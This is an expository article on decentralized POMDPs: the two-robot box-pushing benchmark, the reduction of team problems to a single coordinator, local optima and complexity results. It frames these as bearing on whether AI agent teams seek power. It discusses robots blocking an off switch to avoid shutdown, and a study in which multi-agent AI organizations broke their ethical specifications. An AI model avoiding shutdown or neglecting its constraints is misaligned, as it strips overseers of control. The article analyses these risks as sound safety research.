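# Decentralized POMDPs and power-seeking: when a team of agents can be treated as a single optimizer

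## A team with one reward: the models and the question

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of several agents that share one score but see different parts of the world. Researchers have studied it under that name since 2000, at first for robot teams, radio channels and groups of spacecraft, and more recently for teams of language models. A Dec-POMDP is a single optimization problem because there is one number to maximize. But each agent acts only on its own observations, and there may be no agent that has all the information.

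Theorems about power-seeking show that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal for a single decision-maker to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. These results should also cover a team with one reward if the team counts as a single decision-maker. Otherwise, splitting a system into agents that can barely communicate might offer some protection.

### Two robots and a box

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, motivated the model with two robots that push a box together. Communicating takes time the robots could spend pushing, so a planner has to work out what each robot should do between messages, when that robot can rely only on its own sensors. Seuken and Zilberstein (2012), in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, turned the task into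 a benchmark. Two robots move on a grid that holds two small boxes and a large one. Each can turn left, turn right, move forward or stay. An action succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays where it is. One robot can push a small box, but the large box moves only if both push at once. The team earns 100 for getting the large box to the goal area and 10 for a small one. It loses 0.1 per robot at every step, and 5 whenever a robot runs into a wall or a box it cannot move. The robots cannot communicate. Researchers still use the task, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) includes a version on a six-by-six grid.

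Suppose first that one computer steers both robots and that an overhead camera shows it the entire grid. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here, every arrangement of robots and boxes), a set of actions, a table $P(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The computer can therefore ignore the past, so a policy is a table that assigns an action to each state and time step.

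Now take the camera away. The computer still steers both robots, but all it receives, by radio, is what their front sensors report: an empty cell, a wall, the other robot, a small box or the large box. With the state hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Many arrangements of the grid produce the same readings, so a policy now has to map the history of observations to an action. The history keeps growing, but the computer can compress it into a belief state, a probability for each possible state. After action $a$ and observation $o$ it updates the belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

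$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid a,s')\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

Nothing else in the history would help it choose better. A POMDP is thus an MDP again, with beliefs in place of states.

The last model, the Dec-POMDP, removes the radio. Each robot keeps its own sensor and picks its own action. Neither can now compute the belief state that made the hidden-state problem manageable, because neither has both sets of readings. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) singles out this missing common estimate as a reason why single-agent methods do not carry over directly. Each robot has to reason about the grid and also about what its partner has seen and will do in response.

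The benchmark's probabilities illustrate what the robots lose without a radio. Suppose both robots stand side by side, one cell short of the large box, and both try to move forward. If their chances of success are independent, both arrive with probability 0.81, exactly one arrives with probability 0.18, and neither does with probability 0.01. A computer with both readings would order the push only when both robots are in place. A robot with only its own reading sees the large box in front of it whether or not its partner has arrived, so it must act the same way in both cases. If the rule is "push when you see the large box", then in 18% of runs one robot pushes a box that does not move.

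There is a better rule that needs no messages. A robot that arrives on its first try waits one step, a robot that fails tries again, and any robot then at the box pushes. Each robot now has a 0.99 chance of being in place, and the chance that exactly one is there falls to about 2%. The rule takes one extra step, which loses 0.2 points. It works only because someone designed both halves together.

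### The Dec-POMDP in full

Definitions vary slightly between authors. The one below follows Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, with the starting distribution written out as a separate item. A Dec-POMDP is a tuple $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, b_0 \rangle$, where

- $I$ is a finite set of $n$ agents;
- $S$ is a finite set of states;
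- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, and a joint action $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1,\dots,a_n\rangle$ contains one action per agent;
- $T(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team;
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and a joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ contains one per agent;
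- $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a},s')$ is the probability of joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ when joint action $\mathbf{a}$ has led to state $s'$;
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps;
- $b_0$ is the probability distribution over starting states.

For problems without a fixed end, a discount factor that shrinks later rewards replaces the horizon. With a single agent, the tuple describes a POMDP. If that agent also observes the state, the tuple describes an MDP.

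Agent $i$'s local history $h_{i,t}$ is the sequence of its own actions and observations up to step $t$. A local policy $\pi_i$ maps each local history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A joint policy $\pi = \langle \pi_1,\dots,\pi_n \rangle$ is one local policy per agent, and its expected team return is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) \;\middle|\; b_0, \pi\right].$$

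Solving the problem means finding a joint policy that maximizes $V(\pi)$. Some deterministic joint policy always reaches the maximum, so the agents never need to randomize.

Under these definitions, only a joint policy has a value. Seuken and Zilberstein point out that one cannot score a single agent's policy on its own, because what it achieves depends on what the others do. For example, "push when you see the large box" is excellent with one partner and harmful with another. An agent's local history also does not include the reward, so the agent can carry out its part of the best joint policy without ever learning how the team is doing.

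### How many joint policies there are

The smallest interesting case has two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations. At horizon 2, an agent has three decision points: its first move and its reply to each of the two observations. Two choices at each point give $2^3 = 8$ local policies. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) uses these eight as its running example. Each can be paired with any of the partner's eight, so there are $8^2 = 64$ joint policies. At horizon 3, there are $1+2+4=7$ decision points, $2^7=128$ local policies and $128^2=16{,}384$ joint policies.

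| Horizon | Decision points per agent | Local policies per agent | Joint policies | Policies for one controller with both observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 | about 4.4 trillion |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion | about $1.5 \times 10^{51}$ |

In general, $n$ agents with $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ observations each have

$$|A|^{\,n\,(|\Omega|^H-1)/(|\Omega|-1)}$$

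deterministic joint policies. (An agent with a deterministic policy can reconstruct its own past actions, so only its observations count here.) The horizon sits in an exponent inside an exponent, which is what "doubly exponential" means. The box-pushing robots, with four actions and five observations, already have about $2 \times 10^{37}$ joint policies at horizon 3.

Adding agents also makes the problem harder, though sometimes only slightly. Karabulut and Braun consider interchangeable agents, for which only the number following each local policy matters. Twelve such agents with eight policies each have about 69 billion joint policies but only 50,388 distinct head counts. Using head counts limits the growth from adding agents but not from lengthening the horizon, because the number of local policies still grows as fast as before.

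The last column of the table shows that a central controller that sees both observations has more policies to choose from than the team does, because it can make each agent's action depend on the other's reading. The controller could follow any of the team's joint policies, but at horizon 2 only 64 of its 1,024 policies can be split into two local policies, one for each agent. So the team's best result, the decentralized optimum, can never beat the centralized optimum, which is the best value the agents could reach if they could all share every observation instantly and without losing any reward.

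The team has fewer policies to search than the controller, but finding the best one is harder. The controller can choose its best action separately for each belief, whereas changing one robot's response to "large box" affects every situation in which that robot sees the large box, whatever its partner has seen. Finding the best joint policy is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP-complete), a harder class than the one for POMDPs. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs (2011)* defines the exact value function for the problem and finds that computing it is infeasible for all but the smallest cases.

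### What a shared reward leaves open

A shared reward is not enough to show that a team of agents is really one agent.

Sharing a reward does not give agents the same information. They do have the same information in a multi-agent MDP, a version of the team problem where every agent observes the full state. Amato notes that one can solve this version as an ordinary MDP over joint actions and then give each agent its own column of the resulting table. The agents' actions fit together because they all look up the same state. In the example above, the robots lacked only one bit about each other's position, and that was enough to make them differ from the computer with the radio.

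Nor does it put the agents under common control. When the team runs, each agent's choice depends on its own history, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

No component selects the joint action as a whole, so even agents with identical observations can fail to coordinate. If two agents have two equally good ways to coordinate, they need to have settled on the same one. They can do that in advance, which is why a jointly designed policy can accomplish a good deal without communication. In preliminary runs over ten steps, Seuken and Zilberstein computed box-pushing policies worth 189.32 points, compared with −8.30 for random behavior.

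The shared reward is part of the problem's definition, but the agents that carry out the solution need not represent it. A local policy for a finite horizon is a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each observation. A robot can follow this tree by taking an action, reading its sensor and moving down the matching branch, without storing a reward function or estimating how much reward the team can expect. More sophisticated agents may well represent the team's goal. A language model, for example, often has it in its instructions.

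The optimizer is often whatever produced the joint policy. In the planning literature, a central planner works out all the local policies beforehand and the agents execute them separately, an arrangement that Amato traces to the economic theory of teams in the 1950s and 1960s. Its counterpart in machine learning is centralized training with decentralized execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach for cooperative agents. During training, a component called a critic estimates the value of the team's situation, and it may use the full state and every agent's actions. The agents use these estimates to adjust their policies. During execution, the critic is not used, and each agent has only its local information.

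Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, apply this arrangement to language models. Each model's context window holds its local history, and its action is its written response, including any messages to teammates. All agents receive one joint reward. In one task, set in Minecraft, two agents start on opposite sides of a damaged gap and have to bridge it. Training uses information that the agents lack. A central critic combines all the agents' contexts, and after each episode a labeling rule uses the environment's internal state to record what the agents could not observe. The team doesn't need the critic or the labels once it runs. Central training still affects each agent, however, because each keeps a small network that summarizes its own information and was trained to predict the hidden state and the partner's next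 action.

Even if an inspector finds no central planner among the running agents, their joint policy could still be nearly optimal for the team's reward, so the absence of a planner doesn't show that the team is safe. But a policy fixed in training cannot respond to a new situation the way a running central planner could, which counts in favor of safety.

### Power-seeking, and two questions about teams

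Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They prove that in MDPs with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions gains power by leaving many options open. Many environments where an agent can be shut down have these symmetries. How much this establishes about real AI systems is in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems do not yield a claim strong enough to support the case for existential risk.

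Those results concern one decision-maker that observes the state, so their assumptions may not hold for joint policies. The team can still meet the assumption of optimality, since a joint policy can be optimal for the team's reward whoever computed it, and one can even rewrite a Dec-POMDP as a single decision problem for an imaginary planner. But the theorems also compare sets of things the decision-maker could bring about, and they rely on one set containing a relabeled copy of another. Because decentralization removes 960 of the 1,024 policies, a copy available to the central controller may not be available to the team.

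The other question is whether limited communication keeps teams from reaching the power-seeking optimum, meaning the option-preserving behavior that a fully informed single optimizer would choose. Poor communication can lower a team's reward, as the stranded robot shows, but the best remaining joint policy does not necessarily seek less power. Suppose the grid has an off switch. If one robot can block the switch alone, it can still do so without the radio. But if both robots must act at the same moment to block it, in response to something only one of them can see, they may be unable to do so without the radio.

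Proofs can settle whether the assumptions hold, at least for idealized teams that find their optimum. They reveal little about how large the effect of missing communication is, which has to be computed on models small enough to solve. Both kinds of result are harder to apply to real teams of language models, because training does not produce optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave the extension to learned policies for future work. Experiments that split information among language models can test how close such teams come to what they could do if they pooled all of it.

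Studies of larger agent organizations are less directly relevant. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared multi-agent organizations with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The organizations were better at reaching business goals but worse at following their behavioral specifications. The transcripts suggest that some agents worked on narrow sub-problems and lost sight of the ethical constraints on the whole task, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. A team can evidently behave worse than its members without reaching anything like a team-level optimum, so an organization's bad conduct is not by itself evidence that the power-seeking theorems apply to it.

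## Proofs that a team problem can be rewritten as one decision problem

A shared reward does not mean that any agent in the team maximizes it, but it does allow a proof that every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker. For every joint policy of the team, the single decision-maker has a strategy with exactly the same expected return, and for every such strategy, the team has a joint policy that matches it. This works because the decision-maker chooses rules for how each robot reacts to its own sensor, rather than moving the robots directly.

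### Team theory and the designer

Economists posed the team problem first. In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner studied how best to provide information and allocate it among decision-makers with common interests and beliefs. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* defines a team as having two or more decision variables, which may depend on different information about the environment, and a payoff that is a random variable. Solving the problem means finding good rules for making decisions and for determining who learns what. In a Dec-POMDP, the observation function fixes who learns what, so only the decision rules remain to be found.

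The "common beliefs" matter as much as the common interests. Members of such a team start from the same probabilities, as the agents in a Dec-POMDP do if they all use the same $b_0$ and transition table. An outside planner can therefore reason from probabilities that every member accepts.

*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) describes Marschak and Radner's teams as static and credits the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen with the early work on dynamic teams. In a dynamic team, one member's action can change what another member later sees, so nobody can work out the decisions one at a time. Witsenhausen proposed a "standard form" for such problems in 1973. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) describes the approach that grew out of it. A hypothetical designer knows the model and all its probabilities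 but receives no observations while the system runs. At each time step, the designer chooses the complete decision rule that each agent will use. Because one person is now making a sequence of choices, the problem can be solved by dynamic programming, starting with the last step and working backward.

However, each of the designer's choices is enormous, because it is a set of functions that cover everything each agent might know by then, including things all the agents know and a planner could have looked up.

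### A coordinator who sees what everyone sees

Nayyar and colleagues shrink the planner's set of choices by giving the planner some information. In their common-information approach, an imaginary coordinator knows only what all the agents know in common. It gives each agent a prescription, a function from that agent's private information to an action.

A single step is enough to see how this works. Suppose the two box-pushing robots have one step left. Each may or may not have reached the large box, and its front sensor shows which. Both robots can also see a lamp, which is green when the floor is dry and red when it is wet; the two colors are equally likely. On a dry floor each robot has reached the box with probability 0.9, and on a wet floor with probability 0.4, independently of its partner. Each can push or wait. The team earns 10 if both robots are at the box and both push. Any other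 push costs 5. (These payoffs are simpler than the benchmark's.)

A robot's policy specifies an action for each of four cases (two lamp colors times two sensor readings), so each robot has $2^4 = 16$ policies and the team has 256 joint policies. The coordinator sees the lamp but neither sensor, so for a given color it chooses among only four prescriptions for each robot. The table lists the expected reward of each pair of prescriptions, with the value under a green lamp before the slash and the value under a red lamp after it.

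| Robot 1 \ Robot 2 | Always wait | Push if at the box | Push if not at the box | Always push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 / 0 | −4.5 / −2 | −0.5 / −3 | −5 / −5 |
| Push if at the box | −4.5 / −2 | 7.2 / −0.8 | −5 / −5 | 6.7 / −3.8 |
| Push if not at the box | −0.5 / −3 | −5 / −5 | −1 / −6 | −5.5 / −8 |
| Always push | −5 / −5 | 6.7 / −3.8 | −5.5 / −8 | 6.2 / −6.8 |

The 7.2, for example, is the expected gain from an 81% chance that both robots are there and earn 10, minus the expected loss from an 18% chance that exactly one is there and wastes a push. The best pair is "push if at the box" for both robots when the lamp is green, and "always wait" for both, worth 0, when it is red. The coordinator's best strategy is therefore worth 3.6 on average, and finding it took 16 comparisons per color, or 32 instead of 256. Nayyar and colleagues use an abstract example of the same size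 to introduce the method.

The robots can carry out this strategy without any coordinator. Each robot sees the lamp, so it can follow the ordinary local policy "push if the lamp is green and you are at the box; otherwise wait."

A central computer with both sensor readings would do better. It would order a push only when both robots are at the box, which is worth 8.1 on a dry floor and 1.6 on a wet one, or 4.85 on average. The coordinator cannot reach that figure, because doing so would require strategies that the robots cannot carry out. So the single decision-maker in these theorems is weaker than the fully informed one people tend to picture when they call a team "one agent," and its best value is the decentralized optimum.

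It also matters that the lamp is common knowledge. If only one robot could see it, the best value would drop to 3.2, the same as with no lamp. The informed robot would know when the floor was wet, but if it alone stopped pushing, its partner would keep pushing in vain, and the team would do worse (−2) than if both followed "push if at the box" (−0.8).

### Why the coordinator faces a POMDP

When the problem has several steps, we have to check that the coordinator's problem satisfies the definition of a POMDP. Let $c_t$ be the common information at step $t$, and let $m_{i,t}$ be agent $i$'s private information, meaning its latest observation plus whatever it remembers and has not shared. The coordinator chooses prescriptions $\gamma_t = (\gamma_{1,t},\dots,\gamma_{n,t})$, and agent $i$ takes the action $\gamma_{i,t}(m_{i,t})$. After acting, each agent adds part of its private information to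 a shared memory under a fixed protocol. The protocol might release everything after a delay of a few steps, only the agents' actions, or nothing. Call the newly shared data $z_t$.

The state of the world and all the agents' private information can be treated together as one hidden state, $(s_t, m_{1,t},\dots,m_{n,t})$. Given the prescriptions, this hidden state determines every agent's action, and therefore the reward, the newly shared data and the probabilities of the next hidden state, regardless of earlier history. The problem is therefore a POMDP with prescriptions as its actions and $z_t$ as its observations.

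The coordinator can thus do what any solver of a POMDP does and compress its history into a belief, here a probability for each combination of world state and private information:

$$\beta_t(s,m) = P(s_t = s,\; m_t = m \mid c_t, \gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_{t-1}).$$

It updates this belief by Bayes' rule when new data arrive in the shared memory. The best achievable value satisfies

$$V_t(\beta) = \max_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,\gamma(m)) + V_{t+1}(\beta') \;\big|\; \beta, \gamma\big],$$

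where $\beta'$ is the updated belief and the value after the last step is zero.

The remaining step is to show that the team and the coordinator can achieve the same things. Under any joint policy, once the common information is fixed at its current value, agent $i$'s policy reduces to a function from its private information to an action. This function is a prescription, so the coordinator could have issued it. Conversely, agents given a coordinator's strategy can carry it out themselves, because each agent knows the common information and can use it to look up its own prescription. Each agent can also reconstruct all the earlier prescriptions, because the shared memory never loses anything.

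To compare the two systems, Nayyar and colleagues fix every random draw in the environment and follow both from the start. Both systems receive the same first observations, so they take the same first actions and reach the same next state with the same memory contents. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the returns are equal in every such run, and the expected returns are therefore equal too. This is stronger than showing that the two optima are equal, because it holds for bad policies as well as good ones.

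Mahajan and Mannan argue that even a cleverer planner could not hand out plain actions instead of functions. If one dynamic program is to serve all the agents, each agent must be able to compute the belief the program runs on, so that belief can depend only on common information. A plan that assigned one action to each such belief would make every agent ignore its own sensor, so any plan that uses the sensors has to choose functions. As a result, each agent knows exactly which functions the others are applying but cannot predict their actions.

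The multi-step proof requires that the shared memory keep all its old entries, because the belief update would fail without them. It also requires that each agent update its private memory without using the shared memory. Otherwise, the hidden state would have to include the entire shared record, which grows at every step.

Mahajan and Mannan give an example with very simple prescriptions, in which two devices share one radio channel. Each device can store one packet, and a transmission succeeds only if the channel is idle and the other device is silent. Both devices learn who transmitted and, if anyone did, whether the channel was busy. A device's only relevant private information is whether it holds a packet, so a prescription is one bit that tells the device either to transmit if it has a packet or to stay silent. The coordinator's belief consists of three probabilities, one that each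 device has a packet and one that the channel is busy. With a reward of 1 for a success, a penalty of 0.3 per attempt and a 30% chance of a new packet at each step, the optimal strategy keeps both devices silent for one step after they find the channel busy. At other times it gives the turn to whichever device is more likely to have a packet. The devices mostly alternate, without sending messages about whose turn it is.

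### When the agents share nothing

The construction covers teams that share all, some or none of their information. If all information is common, prescriptions have no private information to depend on, so the coordinator picks actions directly, and its belief is the ordinary belief of a POMDP. The computer that steers both robots by radio is an example. If no information is common, the coordinator observes nothing after the start, so it is in the same position as Witsenhausen's designer.

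Most work on Dec-POMDPs assumes this second situation. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, give its standard form. At each step a central planner picks a joint decision rule $d_t$, which contains one function per agent from local histories to actions. The planner keeps track of the occupancy state, the probability of each combination of hidden state $s$ and joint history $h$ (one local history per agent), given the rules chosen so far:

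$$\xi_t(s,h) = P(s_t = s,\; h_t = h \mid b_0, d_0,\dots,d_{t-1}).$$

An occupancy state resembles a belief, but a belief describes the world after one particular joint history. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012), which uses a simpler occupancy over world states alone, explains that the occupancy averages the beliefs from all the joint histories that could have occurred, weighting each belief by the probability of its history. The planner needs the histories as well as the world states because an agent's rule has to work for all the joint histories that look the same to that agent.

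The update involves no observation:

$$\xi_{t+1}\big(s',(h,\mathbf{a},\mathbf{o})\big) = \mathbf{1}[\mathbf{a}=d_t(h)]\,\sum_{s}\xi_t(s,h)\,T(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})\,O(\mathbf{o}\mid\mathbf{a},s').$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the rule prescribes action $\mathbf{a}$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. This update is deterministic even though the world is random, because the planner never finds out which history occurred and instead tracks the probability of every possible history.

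Before the two robots without a radio leave the workshop, the planner can work out the occupancy state after their first attempt to reach the large box. It assigns probability 0.81 to both robots seeing the box, 0.09 to each case in which only one does, and 0.01 to neither seeing it. Under the rule described earlier, a robot that has arrived then waits, and one that hasn't arrived tries again. After this second step, each robot has three possible histories, with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, so the new occupancy state has nine entries. The planner gets all these numbers by multiplication, with no report from either robot.

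The expected reward of using rule $d$ in occupancy state $\xi$ is

$$R(\xi,d)=\sum_{s,h}\xi(s,h)\,R(s,d(h)),$$

and the optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation

$$V^*_t(\xi_t) = \max_{d_t}\big[R(\xi_t,d_t) + V^*_{t+1}(\xi_{t+1})\big],\qquad V^*_H = 0.$$

Here $\xi_{t+1}$ is the result of the update above. The planner's problem is formally a fully observed MDP, because the planner always knows the occupancy state exactly. The value of any fixed plan for the remaining steps is linear in $\xi$, and the optimal value is the maximum over finitely many such plans, so the value function is piecewise linear and convex. The value functions of ordinary POMDPs have the same property, which is why Dibangoye and colleagues could adapt POMDP algorithms to teams.

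The planner's problem is deterministic, so its solution is a fixed list of rules $d_0,\dots,d_{H-1}$. These rules, grouped by agent, are the joint policy. The planner can compute them all before the first step and is not needed after that.

### What the rewriting costs

The single problem has functions for actions, and there are a great many of them. Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019), in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, give the number of joint prescriptions at step $t$ as

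$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}|A_i|^{|M_{i,t}|},$$

where $|M_{i,t}|$ is the number of different things agent $i$ might privately know. In the lamp example this is $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$. In the box-pushing benchmark, with four actions and five observations, each robot has 25 possible observation histories by the third step. That gives $4^{25}$ rules per robot and about $1.3\times10^{30}$ pairs, from which the planner has to pick one. A central computer with both sensor readings would be choosing among 16 joint actions at that point.

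The state of the rewritten problem is a probability distribution, so it can take a continuous range of values even if the original world has only two states. The distribution also gains entries as histories get longer. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, note that the space of occupancy states grows exponentially with time and with the number of agents.

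Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, who proved that team planning is NEXP-complete, concluded that decentralized problems cannot easily be reduced to centralized ones and solved with established techniques. This is consistent with the proofs above, because the coordinator's conversion in general turns a small team problem into an exponentially larger single-agent one. An easier conversion keeps the original states and treats joint actions and joint observations as those of one agent. It produces a POMDP of about the same size, but for a team with a radio. In the lamp example it would return 4.85, which the robots cannot achieve without one, while the coordinator's conversion returns the correct 3.6. The NEXP-completeness result makes it implausible that any conversion could preserve both the optimum and the size.

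### Agents that improve one at a time

A planner that works on all the rules together can find the team's best joint policy. Agents that each improve their own part may not. A joint policy $\pi^*$ is a person-by-person optimum if no single agent can raise the team's return by changing its own policy alone:

$$V(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i,$$

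where $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the other agents' policies. In the language of game theory, it is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which all players receive the same payoff. The team's best joint policy always satisfies this condition, but worse ones can satisfy it too. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate the problem with a table of shared payoffs:

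| | Agent 2 plays $a$ | Agent 2 plays $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays $a$ | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 plays $b$ | −10 | 6 |

Suppose each agent starts out playing $a$ 90% of the time, and they take turns switching to whatever is best against the other's current behavior. Agent 1's expected payoff is $0.9\times2-0.1\times10=0.8$ from $a$ and $-0.9\times10+0.1\times6=-8.4$ from $b$, so it switches to always playing $a$. Agent 2 then does the same. The team's payoff stays at 2, because either agent would lower it to −10 by switching alone. The outcome depends on the starting point, because an agent prefers $a$ whenever its partner plays $a$ with probability above $4/7$.

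The loss has no upper limit. If the 6 were a million, two agents that always played $a$ would still get only 2, since neither could reach the million by changing only its own action. Mahajan and Mannan note that, in general, a person-by-person optimum can be arbitrarily bad compared with the team's best.

The robots with the lamp have the same problem. When the lamp is green, "always wait" for both robots is a person-by-person optimum worth 0, although they could get 7.2. When the lamp is red and both robots follow "push if at the box," they lose 0.8 on average, but neither can improve the result by being the only one to stop.

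Some problems don't have these traps. Radner proved in 1962 that in static teams with smooth, strictly convex costs, the only person-by-person optimum is the team optimum. Discrete choices like "push" or "wait" lack that smoothness, so his result doesn't cover them. Sinha and colleagues try to escape the traps by making the agents temporarily risk-seeking, so that they give high payoffs more weight than the probabilities warrant. In the table above, an agent that gives the payoff of 6 enough extra weight switches to $b$ even when its partner plays $a$ 90% of the time, and the partner then switches too. The method finds better local optima in the paper's example, but it is guaranteed only to converge to some person-by-person optimum.

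Peralez and colleagues prove that a central planner can also select the rules for a step one agent at a time, with no loss, provided it judges each choice by the best that the remaining agents could then do. In the table, the planner scores agent 1's $a$ at 2 and its $b$ at 6, so it picks $b$. The agents that got stuck did so because they judged each option by what the partner was already doing, not because they chose in sequence.

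So a team whose agents share one objective, and each improve it whenever they can, can still fall far short of what the coordinator would choose. Theorems about optimal policies apply to the coordinator's choice, but not automatically to a team that has stopped at a worse person-by-person optimum.

### Where the maximization happens

The equivalence proofs show that a team problem has one objective and that a single maximization, over prescriptions or joint decision rules, yields its best joint policy. They do not require any part of the running team to perform that maximization. Mahajan and Mannan call the coordinator fictitious and use it only to explain the method. Every calculation they assign to it uses only information that all the agents have, so any agent could do it.

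Zhang and colleagues built a planner for agents that defend a computer network and cannot instantly share what they observe or do. Each agent runs its own copy of the coordinator's search while the system is operating. The search relies on random sampling, so the agents share a random number generator, which keeps the copies identical without any messages. Each agent therefore physically carries out the coordinator's maximization, and removing one agent would not remove it from the team.

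It is absent from a team that only follows policies computed in advance, as the box-pushing robots can. Yet both kinds of team can follow the same joint policy and earn the same return, so an inspector who watched only their behavior might be unable to tell them apart.

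## Proofs about how hard optimal team planning is

Some computer has to find the team's joint policy, whether the team runs the coordinator's search itself or follows policies that a planner worked out beforehand. Complexity theory limits how quickly any algorithm can do this. The limit is severe for two or more agents with different observations, and part of it is a theorem, so no future discovery can overturn it. But the proofs don't show that teams of AI agents can never get very good at pursuing a shared goal, including a harmful one.

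### From one agent to two

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no questions, so they restate the planning problem as whether any policy has an expected return of at least $K$. Finding the best possible return is at least as hard, because knowing it settles the question for every $K$. For finite horizons, the classification is as follows.

| Model | Information | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent sees the state | P-complete |
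| POMDP | One agent sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP, two or more agents | The agents' observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | Even together, the observations may not reveal the state | NEXP-complete |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A computer can solve problems in P in time that grows polynomially with the input's size. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory, but they may take far longer to solve.

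Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the single-agent results in 1987, and Bernstein and colleagues added the results for teams. All these results assume that the horizon is smaller than the number of states. Without this assumption, a few digits could specify an enormous horizon, and the proofs that these problems belong to their complexity classes would fail. The problems are at least this hard even without the assumption.

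The complexity class NEXP extends NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to find. In NEXP, the proof can be exponentially long, and checking it can take exponential time.

For a team problem, the proof is a joint policy whose expected return reaches $K$. In the box-pushing benchmark, with five observations and a horizon of 10, each robot's policy has about 2.4 million entries. To compute the expected return, a checker may have to go through almost 4 trillion sequences of joint observations. Checking one joint policy is still far less work than trying them all, because the number of joint policies has about 2.9 million digits.

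A central controller's policy is even longer, yet finding the best one takes much less memory. The planner can work out the best action after one history, keep the resulting value and erase its working before moving on to the next. It can't do this for a team, because each robot's response has to suit every history its partner might have seen. The planner therefore has to store all of these responses, and there are exponentially many.

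### The tiling construction

Bernstein and colleagues prove that team planning is as hard as any problem in NEXP by translating a known NEXP-complete puzzle into it. The puzzle has a square board with $n$ cells on each side and a few types of tile. Rules specify which types may sit side by side, which may sit one above the other, and which type must go in the top left corner. The question is whether tiles can fill the whole board without breaking a rule. The input gives $n$ in binary, so a short input can specify a huge board. For example, $n = 1{,}024$ takes only eleven binary digits but gives a board of more than a million cells.

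The translation turns the puzzle into a quiz for two agents. The environment picks two cells at random, one bit at a time, and shows the coordinates of one cell to agent 1 and those of the other to agent 2. Each agent then names a tile for its own cell. The environment makes four checks:

1. If the agents have the same cell, they must name the same tile.
2. If agent 1 has the top left corner, it must name the required tile.
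3. If agent 1's cell is directly to the left of agent 2's, the two tiles must satisfy the side-by-side rule.
4. If agent 1's cell is directly above agent 2's, the two tiles must satisfy the vertical rule.

The team gets 0 if its answers pass, and −1 otherwise.

A local policy in this quiz assigns a tile to every cell the agent might see, so it fills the whole board. If a valid filling exists, both agents can use it and never lose a point. Conversely, a team with an expected reward of 0 must pass the checks for every pair of cells. The first check guarantees that both agents use the same filling, and the other three guarantee that the filling obeys the rules. The best expected reward is therefore 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

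Keeping the model small is hard because a state that recorded both cells would need about $n^4$ values, which is exponential in the length of the puzzle's description. Bernstein and colleagues instead have the environment reveal the cells' positions bit by bit, and the state contains only the latest bit, a counter and a running record for each of the four checks. For example, adding 1 to a binary number turns any 1s at the end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. If two numbers are generated from the lowest bit upward, checking whether one is exactly 1 more than the other therefore takes very little memory. On the board with a million cells, revealing both positions takes only 40 steps.

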